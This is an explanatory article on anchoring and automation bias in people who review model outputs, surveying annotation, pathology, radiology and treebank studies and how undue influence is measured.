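# Anchoring and overreliance when people review model outputs

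## What it means for a person to review a model's output

Anchoring and overreliance are two ways a machine's proposed answer can change the judgement of the person checking it. Psychologists have studied anchoring since the 1970s, and engineers saw overreliance in cockpits and control rooms long before large language models (LLMs) were used to label text. Both now occur in the ordinary work of reviewing a model's output, where a person looks at a label, score or diagnosis that the model has already filled in and either keeps or changes it.

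In 2022, New York City's health department and its partners held small group conversations about vaccine decisions and community resources during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers then listed 20 themes for sorting what people had said. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave 200 passages from those conversations to paid online annotators, who selected the themes, if any, that applied to each passage. Some annotators saw only the passage. Others also saw a language model's "suggested tags" listed below it, which they could ignore. For another group, the interface had already highlighted the model's choices, and annotators could keep or change them.

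Each highlighted theme is a suggestion, meaning a label, score or answer that a person sees before giving a final judgement. In pre-annotation, a machine fills in labels and people correct them instead of starting with an empty form. The annotators who saw only the passage provide an unaided baseline, which consists of judgements on the same items by people who saw no suggestion. Researchers need this baseline to tell whether the suggestion had any effect.

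### Review and its alternatives

Review differs from other ways of getting a human label in that the reviewer sees the model's answer before forming their own.

A person who labels from scratch sees only the item and the instructions. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), a paper on checking the facts in peer reviews, two of the authors sorted 178 review comments that GPT-5.5 had already sorted. They read each comment, an expert's reasons for calling it wrong and the paper under review, but not the model's label, and they took the comments in different random orders. They disagreed on 38 comments, and the model's labels could not have influenced their agreement on the other 140.

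Other projects have a person compare two finished labels. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a human annotator and an LLM each label the whole dataset, and a human judge decides where they conflict. *QuanReview* (2026) describes software that does this for marked stretches of text, matching the human's marks with the model's and sending conflicting pairs to a reviewer. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) compares two models' answers on French medical directories from the 1880s to the 1900s. When the models agree, the software accepts their answer, and when they differ, a person looks at the page and decides. Yi argues that this weakens anchoring, because the person faces two conflicting answers instead of one to accept or reject. A visible conflict does give people a reason to look, but the two models agreed on over 85% of 13,595 fields. Apart from random spot checks, those fields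 were accepted without human review, on the assumption that two different models seldom make the same mistake.

A compromise is to show reviewers the model's output only after they have committed to a first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' attributes from text in several languages, did this with its annotators.

### Why projects choose review

Labelling from scratch is slow and expensive, and people who do it disagree a lot. Beck, Eckman and colleagues write in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) that pre-annotation can cut labelling time from weeks to days. Yi cites earlier work that cut costs by 50 to 96% by having people relabel only the items on which the model was least confident. Review projects are also easy to set up, since common annotation platforms such as Label Studio, Prodigy and Doccano already support them, as *CALICO* (2026) notes.

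*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compared reviewing a model's labels with labeling independently. Two annotators first checked an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 fragments of text. The researchers then hid the model's labels and asked for independent ones. Independent labeling took about 50% longer and agreement fell slightly, so the project understandably went back to review. But two people who start from the same suggestions will tend to agree for that reason alone, so the small drop is weak evidence about which labels were better. Schroeder and colleagues found that review saved no time, so the time saving is not guaranteed either.

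Much of this work produces training data, the labelled examples from which a model learns. Beck and colleagues mention driverless cars and misinformation detection as examples. Other projects use review to make reference labels, which count as correct when someone scores a model or a person. For *NightIQA* (2026), a test of how well models judge the quality of night-time photographs, four leading models described each image. The project filled in the form with annotations that at least three models agreed on, and annotators then verified or corrected them. For *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of AI for recruitment, a model suggests screening decisions while human experts "retain final authority" over the labels. That authority doesn't show how far the suggestions shaped the experts' decisions. Some tools are designed to limit this influence. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for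 testing AI applications, reviewers see a model's proposed label but must pick one from the full list, because an approve button would make agreement too easy.

Social scientists use review to code texts, which means assigning passages to categories in order to count them. The New York themes are an example. The count is often the finding, so a shift in the labels changes the result.

The same arrangement supports decisions about people. Beck and colleagues point to radiologists who look at scans that software has flagged and judges who consult a computed risk score. A teacher who opens an essay that a machine has already marked is in much the same position. The stakes and expertise differ from those in annotation, but in each case the model produces its output before the person decides, so evidence from a hospital can bear on a labelling project.

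### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a person's judgement towards a value they saw beforehand. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

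Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the given value and adjust too little. Some later psychologists prefer the explanation that considering a value brings to mind the evidence that fits it. In annotation, for example, a reader who has just seen "mistrust of vaccines" highlighted might go through the passage and find some mistrust. A few later experiments with openly random numbers failed to find the effect, so the wheel experiment may not be the most dependable case. It is also an unusual case, because a model's suggestion, unlike a random number, is normally plausible and often right, which gives people a good reason to move towards it.

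### Automation bias and its two errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. That information may be the person's own correct judgement.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguishes two errors that follow from overreliance. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

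Skitka's team tested whether people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and whether they follow its instructions when those are wrong. In the experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Although the students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong, they followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six.

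The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when its announcements and instructions were each 94% reliable, so exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain their mistakes. The omission result is stronger than the commission result because both groups faced the same six events. The commission figure has no comparison group, since students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Although the aid caused some mistakes that students would not have made alone, it improved their overall performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.68.

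In a labelling project, a reviewer makes a commission error by leaving a wrong highlighted theme in place, and an omission error by failing to add a theme that the model did not highlight. There is little room for omission errors in a form with one pre-filled label per item, but a lot in a long document where the reviewer must find every relevant passage, because attention goes to what the model has marked. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) used LLMs to help sort 257 papers. Its authors checked every proposed tag against the paper and the tag's definition, then searched the paper for concerns that the models had missed. Simply approving the suggestions would have skipped this extra search.

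### Where the two biases overlap

Anchoring can occur with a value from any source, and the wheel-of-fortune experiment suggests it may occur even when people have no reason to trust the value. Automation bias is specific to automated sources, and it includes failing to look as well as failing to adjust. An omission error involves no anchor in the usual sense, unless a blank field counts as a value.

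Researchers also measure automation bias and anchoring differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They counted automation bias when an expert replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one after seeing faulty advice. They measured anchoring as the weight the AI's number carried in the final estimate, whether the number was accurate or not. They treat anchoring as a form of automation bias, which works when the anchor is a machine's output but would be backwards as a general claim about psychology, since people also anchor on things other than machine outputs.

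Anchoring on a suggestion is an error only when the person gives it more weight than it deserves. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving roughly half the weight to well-meant, independent advice would generally be rational.

Overreliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley made a similar distinction, using "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Underreliance occurs too, and Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people turn against an algorithm after watching it err, even one that outperforms human judges overall. Both terms describe an outcome without identifying its cause. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software didn't flag may have trusted the software, may have been tired, or might have missed that tumour on any day.

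The European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 to the uses the Act lists in an annex, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, as updated in October 2026.

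### One-way drift

Projects often have several people judge each item and take the average or the majority, expecting individual errors to cancel. Showing everyone the same suggestion can prevent this by pushing their answers in the same direction. Suppose the true share of tumour cells in an image is 40%, and five pathologists working alone estimate 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. Their average is correct. If all five instead see a model's estimate of 60 and move halfway towards it, they answer 45, 47.5, 50, 52.5 and 55. The average is now 50, and adding more pathologists who are influenced in the same way would not correct it. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has also halved, so the panel looks more reliable than before.

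This kind of shift is called one-way drift. Many people's judgements move towards the model, so averaging them does not remove the shift. Schroeder and colleagues warn that simply reviewing LLM suggestions "will nudge" the labels towards the model, even when people are free to change them. The drift is not always harmful. If the true share had been 55%, the same suggestion would have improved the average. For the New York themes, it may be hard to call the drift right or wrong, because reasonable readers differ over whether a passage expresses mistrust. The drift then changes whose reading the dataset records.

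Researchers need to find out three things about any review process: whether the suggestion changes people's judgements, whether that change makes the judgements worse, and whether the errors cancel across people. They can answer the first by comparing judgements made with and without the suggestion. For the second, they also need reference labels that the suggestion did not influence, and subjective tasks may have none that everyone accepts. For the third, they need several people's judgements on the same items, with and without the suggestion, and they have to check the combined answer as well as each person's score.

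## How undue influence is defined and measured

Following good advice is reasonable, so researchers need some idea of how far a reviewer should move towards a model's answer before they can call the model's influence undue.

### How far a person should move

For estimates on a scale, there is a standard statistical answer. Suppose a pathologist and a model each estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, and neither has a general tendency to guess high or low. Let h be the typical size of the pathologist's errors (their standard deviation) and a the typical size of the model's. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if the two nearly always err together. The final estimate will be most accurate on average if the pathologist gives the model's number this weight:

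weight = (h² − r × h × a) / (h² + a² − 2 × r × h × a)

If the pathologist and the model are equally accurate, the model's estimate should get a weight of one half, which justifies the rule of thumb of splitting the difference. If the pathologist is typically off by 12 points and the model by 6, and their errors are unrelated, the model's weight is 144/180, or 0.8. A pathologist who first thought 30% and then sees the model's 60% should answer 54%.

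If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same crowded patches of tissue lead both the pathologist and the model to err, the model's weight rises to 1, and the pathologist would do best to copy its number. A less accurate estimate is useful mainly when its errors differ from those of the more accurate one. If the accuracies were reversed, the model's number would deserve a weight of 0.2 with unrelated errors and 0 with a correlation of 0.5.

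People often move too little towards advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average. The pathologists in their own study gave the AI nearly half the weight, which they call moderate anchoring. But equal weight would be about right if the pathologists and the AI were equally accurate.

The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose an annotator who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time disagree about whether a passage expresses mistrust. If both labels are equally common and the errors are unrelated, the odds in favour of the model's label are (85/15) ÷ (70/30), or 17 to 7. The model's label is then correct about 71% of the time, so the annotator should switch. If the model were right only 66.5% of the time, its label would be correct in about 46% of such disagreements, and the annotator should not switch.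 These are averages, and an annotator who is unusually sure about a passage has more reason to keep their own label.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a definition of bias. They asked 227 radiologists for the probability that a chest X-ray showed various conditions, with and without an AI's predictions. They describe a radiologist's final belief as a sum of log odds (the logarithm of the odds, which lets separate pieces of evidence add up):

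final log odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1 and counts only the evidence from the AI that adds to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is larger than d, which means the radiologist overweights the AI, and automation neglect when b is smaller. They also allow for double counting. The AI's assessment and the radiologist's are based on the same X-ray, so some of their evidence overlaps, and a radiologist who treats the two as independent counts the overlap twice.

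Giving the AI too little weight relative to their own reading does radiologists no harm compared with having no AI, as long as they weigh their own reading correctly. Their belief moves in the right direction but stops short. Double counting, which means ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own, can push the belief past the right answer. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, radiologists made both mistakes. Their answers moved towards the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of the AI and the radiologists' readings would have scored 0.88. So a person can trust an AI too little overall and still be misled by it on particular cases.

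### Measuring movement on a scale

The usual measure for numerical estimates is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A pathologist who first estimates 30, sees the model's advice of 60 and settles on 45 has a weight of advice of 15/30, or 0.5. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so the measure excludes cases in which person and model agreed from the start. Values can also fall outside 0 to 1. A pathologist who reacts against the advice and drops to 24 scores −0.2, and one who overshoots to 66 scores 1.2.

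Many researchers clip values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can change the result. If one reviewer scores −0.5 and another 0.5, their average is 0, but after clipping it is 0.25, so a group that did not move on average seems to have followed the model. Clipping the values of reviewers who overshoot lowers the average instead.

In 2022, Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, used a version that cannot leave the range:

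relative dependence = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. With a first estimate of 30 and advice of 60, the measures compare as follows.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Clipped | Relative dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
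| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 66 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The two measures agree when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Outside that range, relative dependence is hard to interpret. The pathologist who moved away from the advice, to 24, scores 0.14, the same as one who moved about four points towards it. The one who overshot the advice seems to have relied on the model less than one who copied it exactly.

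The formula is also undefined when all three numbers are equal. Rosbach and colleagues exclude those cases. Lee and colleagues replace a difference of zero with 0.01, so someone who agreed with the AI all along gets a score of one half.

The study by Lee and colleagues also shows that measured influence depends on which decisions are averaged. In it, 257 business students in South Korea rated companies' credit on a 20-step scale, first alone and then after seeing an AI's rating. They could change a rating only if they said they accepted the AI's advice, and they accepted it in 2,520 of 7,710 decisions. Lee and colleagues calculated relative dependence for those decisions only, so it would overstate the AI's influence on the full set of ratings.

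When the AI's rating was further from their own, students accepted the advice more often but then moved a smaller share of the way towards it. The measured influence therefore depends on how large and small gaps are weighted. A tiny gap can also produce an absurd score: somebody who starts at 58, sees 60 and ends at 63 has a weight of advice of 2.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses two summaries. One drops cases with a gap of less than five units, clips the remaining scores and averages them for each person before averaging across people. The other fits a single weight to all the cases at once, which in effect weights each case by the square of its gap. If a reviewer moves 80% of the way across a gap of 5 and 20% of the way across a gap of 30, the simple average is 0.5 and the fitted weight is about 0.22, so two papers could report different numbers for identical behaviour.

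People change their estimates even without advice, so the weight of advice can be above zero when the advice had no influence. A pathologist might estimate 30% for an image and 38% two weeks later, without ever seeing a model's estimate of 44%. The weight of advice would still be 8/14, or 0.57. Shifts toward the model will happen more often than chance would suggest, because a second attempt after an unusually low first estimate tends to land nearer the truth, and so nearer to any decent model's estimate. Fitting a regression to the estimates does not remove the problem. Having some people estimate twice without the model would show how large it is, but Rosbach and colleagues, whose two readings were two weeks apart, had no such group.

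Researchers also disagree about whether a high or low score indicates anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues treat the AI's estimate as the anchor and read a high score as a sign of bias, while Lee and colleagues treat the person's own first estimate as the anchor and read a low score that way. A reader who compares anchoring across the two papers without checking this would get the comparison backwards.

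### Measuring errors on labels

Most labels have no distance between them, so researchers count mistakes instead. Beck and colleagues use two rates:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions the reviewer accepts / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions the reviewer marks as wrong / all right suggestions

Each participant was scored on seven suggestions, four wrong and three right. A participant who accepts one wrong suggestion and rejects one right one has an undercorrection rate of 25% (one of four), an overcorrection rate of 33% (one of three) and an accuracy of 71% (five of seven).

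Reporting both the undercorrection rate and the overcorrection rate helps because a reviewer's accuracy depends so much on the model. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has an undercorrection rate of 100% and an overcorrection rate of zero. This reviewer's accuracy is 43% on these seven suggestions, but 95% in a project whose model is right 95% of the time.

Neither rate isolates the influence of the suggestion. The participants were checking emissions figures against tables in company reports, and some of the AI's errors were figures that should not have been chosen under the rules about which figures count. A participant who misunderstood those rules would accept such a figure even with little trust in the AI, and might have picked the same one without the suggestion.

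Counting how often people drop a correct first answer for the model's wrong one is a closer measure of influence, but the rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 judgements and in 20 of them starts out right while the model is wrong. If the reviewer switches to the model's answer in 5 of those, the rate is 5% of all judgements but 25% of the cases in which a switch could have happened. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all aided judgements, so their 38 cases out of 560 come to about 7%. That figure fairly describes how often people switched to a wrong answer, but it understates how readily they gave in when the AI contradicted a correct one.

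They also had to decide when a percentage estimate was correct, and counted it as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. A change from 24% to 26% can therefore count as an overturned judgement, while a change from 90% to 40% cannot.

An overturn rate also leaves out the mistakes that the model prevented. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) includes a table of every combination of the truth, the decision a person makes with the AI, and the decision the same person would have made without it. In the paper's invented example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Clinicians working alone find 145 of those cancers, and clinicians with the AI find 160. The gain of 15 is 25 cancers found because of the AI minus 10 missed because of it, and a hospital that looks only at the totals would not learn about those 10.

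### What each study design can identify

The simplest design randomly assigns people to work with or without suggestions. If the groups are large enough, the difference between them is the average effect of showing suggestions, and nobody has to review an item twice. But each person appears in only one group, so the researcher sees the 145 and the 160 in Lehner and Yeo's example but not the 25 and the 10. The design is also expensive when the reviewers are specialists whose skill varies a lot, because averaging out their differences takes many of them.

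Researchers can calculate the weight of advice and the overturn rate when the same people judge the same items before and after seeing the model's suggestion. But people may defend an answer they have already written down, and a second look may improve their judgments regardless of the model. This design may also understate how much a label influences reviewers when it is on the screen from the start, as in ordinary review.

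Agarwal and colleagues combined several designs. In one, 159 radiologists read different patients' cases with and without the AI. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. A third group of 35 read 50 patients' cases without the AI and then again with it. Memory did not seem to be a problem in the repeated readings, since radiologists moved towards a prediction that was on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session. Few projects have the resources for this much checking, but combining designs makes the results easier to trust than those of any one design alone.

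Planting errors lets researchers control when the suggestion is wrong. Beck and colleagues wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves for tables whose answers experts had already agreed on, so they knew which suggestions a careful reviewer should reject. They could then randomly assign participants to different versions of the task, for instance requiring some to type in the correct value, and see whether undercorrection changed. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's, and they usually have to be more common than errors in real work to produce enough data.

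Because everyone in that experiment saw suggestions, it can show that one way of organising the review leaves more errors uncorrected than another, but it cannot measure how much the suggestions increased wrong answers. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong labels. If 40% of people working alone choose the same wrong labels, the suggestions had no effect. If only 10% do, the suggestions account for 30 of the 40 percentage points.

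A study with no unaided baseline cannot measure anchoring, because people may agree with a model for other reasons, such as both being right or both making the same natural mistake. The baseline can come from a separate group or from the same people's earlier answers. Asking people afterwards what they would have decided alone is a poor substitute. Lehner and Yeo warn that once experts know an answer was a mistake, hindsight makes them confident they would have avoided it, which inflates the number of errors that people blame on the AI.

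### When people trust a false accuracy figure

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines anchoring much as Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias. The weight a person gives the AI's output is an exponent, β, and anchoring means a β above 1, so that the output counts for more than it should. The paper's experiment on predicting students' grades is a good test of these definitions because the researchers deliberately gave people an exaggerated idea of the AI's accuracy. They measured how often people agreed with the AI, which is a simpler measure than β.

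In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 students, chosen so that the AI was right about 85% of them, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. Its accuracy on the test set was 66.5%. The workers then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, so only 58.3% of the predictions the workers saw were correct.

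Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, with the time set by block. On the eight reversed predictions, disagreement with the AI rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time reduces anchoring, but the trend was barely distinguishable from zero, and the study had no comparison group working without the AI. People also form better opinions of their own when they have longer to study the facts, so even a perfectly reasonable worker would disagree with wrong predictions more often.

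The second experiment, with 479 workers, did include an unaided group. The researchers also gave the AI fewer facts than the workers had. Workers who didn't see the AI's predictions still matched them 62.3% of the time, so this much agreement can occur without any influence. Workers who saw the predictions agreed with them considerably more often.

The clearest comparison is on students for whom the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low. Unaided workers got 61.8% of these students right, while workers who saw the AI's prediction and had the same 25 seconds got 37.5% right. This is good evidence that the predictions changed people's answers and made them less accurate on these students.

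Yet overall accuracy hardly differed. The unaided group scored 61.9%, the AI alone 60%, and the four groups with the AI between 61% and 61.9%. In the group compared above, the suggestions raised workers' accuracy from about 70% to about 81% where the AI was right and lowered it from about 50% to about 31% where it was wrong, as calculated from the published percentages. Since the AI was right for three in five students, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

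In the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) objects to calling any of this a bias. The workers had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and their practice round confirmed it, so relying on that figure was sensible given what they knew. Collins points out that they could have avoided losing accuracy when the AI was wrong only by ignoring it entirely, which would also have given up the gains when it was right. Collins adds that in most statistical tasks the model outperforms the person, and the more common mistake is to adjust the model's answer too much.

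Collins is right about the definition. Someone who believes an AI is 85% accurate, and whose own errors are unrelated to the AI's, should overrule it only when more than 85% sure of their own answer. Unaided workers were right about 62% of the time, so few can have been that sure very often. One would therefore expect even a perfectly rational worker who had been misinformed to lose accuracy on the cases where the AI errs, so that loss cannot show irrationality.

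The agreement rate cannot establish whether workers were anchored either. A worker who believes the 85% figure and weighs it correctly (β = 1) treats the AI's prediction as odds of about 5.7 to 1, and so does a worker who knows the true figure is 66.5% but overweights it with a β of about 2.5. The two would give the same answers, but under Rastogi and colleagues' definition only the second is anchored. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to ask workers how accurate they thought the AI was, or to give some of them the true figure.

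Collins's objection does not make the effect harmless. If this had been a labelling project, the dataset would contain the wrong labels whether the workers were biased or merely misinformed. But the remedy depends on the cause. Urging reviewers to resist the model makes sense if they give too much weight to a figure they understand. If they are acting sensibly on a false figure, the project should correct it and measure the model's accuracy on the items that people will review.

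## Annotation experiments with taggers, parsers and classifiers

Researchers had people correct machine-made labels for decades before LLMs existed. Much of this early work concerned grammar. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and a parser identifies which words in a sentence depend on which others. Researchers train these programs on text that people have annotated and test them on other annotated text. If the annotators started from a program's output, its mistakes can end up in both the training and test data.

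### The Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank is a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English. At the start of the project, its makers compared tagging every word by hand with correcting the output of a tagger that made errors on 7 to 9% of words. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) describes the experiment. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand and then corrected the tagger's output on four others.

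Annotators took 20 minutes per 1,000 words to correct a tagger's output and 44 minutes to tag by hand. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging by hand. Measured against a benchmark, the corrected texts had errors on 4.0% of words and the hand-tagged texts on 5.4%. Correction seemed better on all three measures, and the project adopted it.

The gain in speed is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Every annotator did the hand tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they started correcting. They had also trained for 15 hours on correcting and only six on tagging. The benchmark may also have favored correcting. The team made it by converting the tags of an older collection, the Brown Corpus, and correcting them by hand, and the tagger had learned from the Brown Corpus too. If an old Brown error survived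 in the benchmark, an annotator who left the same error in the tagger's output would have been marked right.

### What happens with a worse tagger

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, asked how accurate a tagger has to be for its output to be worth correcting. They trained eight versions of one tagger on sets of 10 to about 38,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. Accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators then corrected the output of all eight.

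Only the worst tagger slowed annotators down noticeably. A tagger trained on 50 sentences, with 81.6% accuracy, saved about as much time as the best one. Fort and Sagot think this is because annotators must read every sentence anyway, so a few extra corrections add little time until errors become very common. This suggests that taggers could save annotators time even in languages with hardly any annotated text.

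To look for bias, they had both annotators tag 50 sentences by hand and later tag the same sentences again with suggestions shown. The suggestions came from the best tagger for half the sentences and from the 81.6% tagger for the other half. The percentages of correct tags were as follows.

| Annotator | Tagger | By hand | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 96.4% accurate | 98.4 | 98.2 |
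| Stronger | 81.6% accurate | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Weaker | 96.4% accurate | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Weaker | 81.6% accurate | 94.6 | 95.2 |

The weaker annotator did better with both taggers, especially the good one. The stronger annotator, who had tagged text before, performed about the same with the good tagger and worse with the poor one. Fort and Sagot found the new mistakes so obvious that they attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when working by hand, but felt they were also more likely to overlook things that way.

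The kind of error changed as well. Working by hand, the stronger annotator made scattered mistakes. With the best tagger's suggestions, the number of mistakes was almost the same, but they became more systematic, such as marking past participles as adjectives, which the tagger itself tended to do. Scattered errors are less harmful because a second annotator will usually not repeat them, and a model trained on the labels cannot learn much from them, though it can learn a repeated confusion between participles and adjectives.

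Results from two annotators show little more than that these effects are possible. The stronger annotator's drop of 2.3 points is about 12 words out of 523, which one bad session might explain. With only one person at each skill level, the effect of skill can't be separated from other differences between the two. They were also seeing the sentences for a second time, which may have helped. The reference labels came from the Penn Treebank, where people had made them by correcting a tagger's output, and all eight taggers had been trained on Treebank labels. Some of the weaker annotator's gain probably came from picking up the Treebank's conventions through the suggestions. This is an improvement if the aim is to follow those conventions, but it isn't evidence of better grammatical judgement.

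Other studies found larger gains from imperfect tools. *GiesKaNe* (2025), a paper on building a treebank, cites a 2014 finding that suggestions at least 70% accurate made annotators 25 to 35% faster and 5 to 7% more accurate, in relative terms. It also describes work by Eckhoff and Berdičevskis on Old East Slavic, where a parser that got about 78% of words right saved experienced annotators 6 to 17% of their time and inexperienced ones 15 to 32%, with no difference in accuracy.

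### Three sets of labels for the same sentences

By 2016, treebank projects in many languages, including German, French and Arabic, had followed the Penn method. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested how the method affected the labels and the scores of parsers measured against those labels.

The annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and five months of experience annotating the same kind of text, essays by learners of English. A complete annotation gives each word's part of speech, the word it depends on (its head) and the type of relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" as its object.

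The experiment covered 360 sentences. For each one, the researchers assigned the students at random to the following jobs:

1. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, and another reviewed that annotation.
2. A third student reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo.
3. A fourth reviewed the output of a different parser, RBG.
4. The fifth acted as judge, ranking the finished versions wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from.

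Reviewers did not know whether a person or a parser had produced the annotation in front of them. They also had to mark each word as approved or corrected, so they could not skip one by accident.

This gave the researchers three sets of reference labels for the same sentences, and they scored both parsers against all three. The figures below are labelled attachment scores, the percentage of words for which a parser got both the head and the relation right.

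| Reference labels made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The Turbo and RBG parsers were practically tied on the human-based labels. Turbo scored more than four points higher than RBG on labels made from Turbo's output, and RBG scored about three and a half points higher than Turbo on labels made from RBG's output. Berzak and colleagues attribute this to parser-specific bias, meaning that reviewers leave in place some choices peculiar to the parser they are correcting. A team that built its test set by correcting its own parser's output could easily conclude that its parser was the best.

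Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on labels made from the other parser's output than on the human-based labels. The reviewers of those labels had not seen the output of the parser being scored, so they can't have copied from it. But the two parsers had learned from the same annotated text and made many of the same choices, and reviewers approved some that a person starting from scratch would not have made. This parser-shared bias is harder to notice because it raises the scores of all similar parsers without changing their ranking.

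Together, the two biases made the parsers look much more accurate than they did against human-based labels. When the reference labels came from each parser's own output, Turbo's error rate fell from 17.7% to 10.8% and RBG's fell from 18.0% to 12.1%, an average reduction of about 36%.

The judges' rankings are evidence against the idea that the parsers scored higher because correcting their output produced better labels. Where the human-based labels differed from those based on Turbo, judges preferred the human-based version 62 to 64% of the time, depending on the type of label. They preferred it to the RBG-based version 57 to 61% of the time, though the preference on parts of speech was small enough to be chance.

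The judges preferred the human-based label much more strongly where a reviewer had approved something that only one parser proposed, choosing it in 74 to 85% of cases. Where both parsers had proposed the same thing and the person working from scratch had not, the judges were nearly evenly split on parts of speech and relations, and they preferred the human-based choice of head 58% of the time. So parser-specific bias clearly lowered the quality of the labels. Most of the shared bias seems to have involved choices about which trained people could reasonably differ, but the shared bias still raised the parsers' scores.

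The comparison of quality was slightly unfair to correction, because two students had worked on each human-based annotation and only one on each parser-based annotation. The second student must have caught some slips. Marcus and colleagues had compared one person's tagging with one person's correcting, which may partly explain why they reached the opposite conclusion. But the second student's work can't explain why each parser did best on labels made from its own output, so the evidence for anchoring is much firmer than the evidence about overall quality.

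Berzak and colleagues suggest having people review the annotations on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. They also found that when no parser was involved, independently made and reviewed annotations of 300 Penn Treebank sentences matched on 95.65% of part-of-speech tags. Taggers had been scoring above 97% against the Treebank's own labels for over a decade. Some of that difference may come from the tagger output the Treebank began with, but it's difficult to say how much, because taggers also learn the habits of the Treebank's annotators from its many examples.

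### Favourable results from Czech and Alsatian

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found no such loss of quality. They were about to annotate two million words of Czech and wanted to know whether to start from a parser's output. Four annotators worked in two pairs on eight texts of 1,250 words. For each text, one pair corrected the parser's output while the other annotated from scratch, and the pairs swapped methods for the next text. Nobody saw a text twice, so memory could not affect the results as it might have in Fort and Sagot's experiment.

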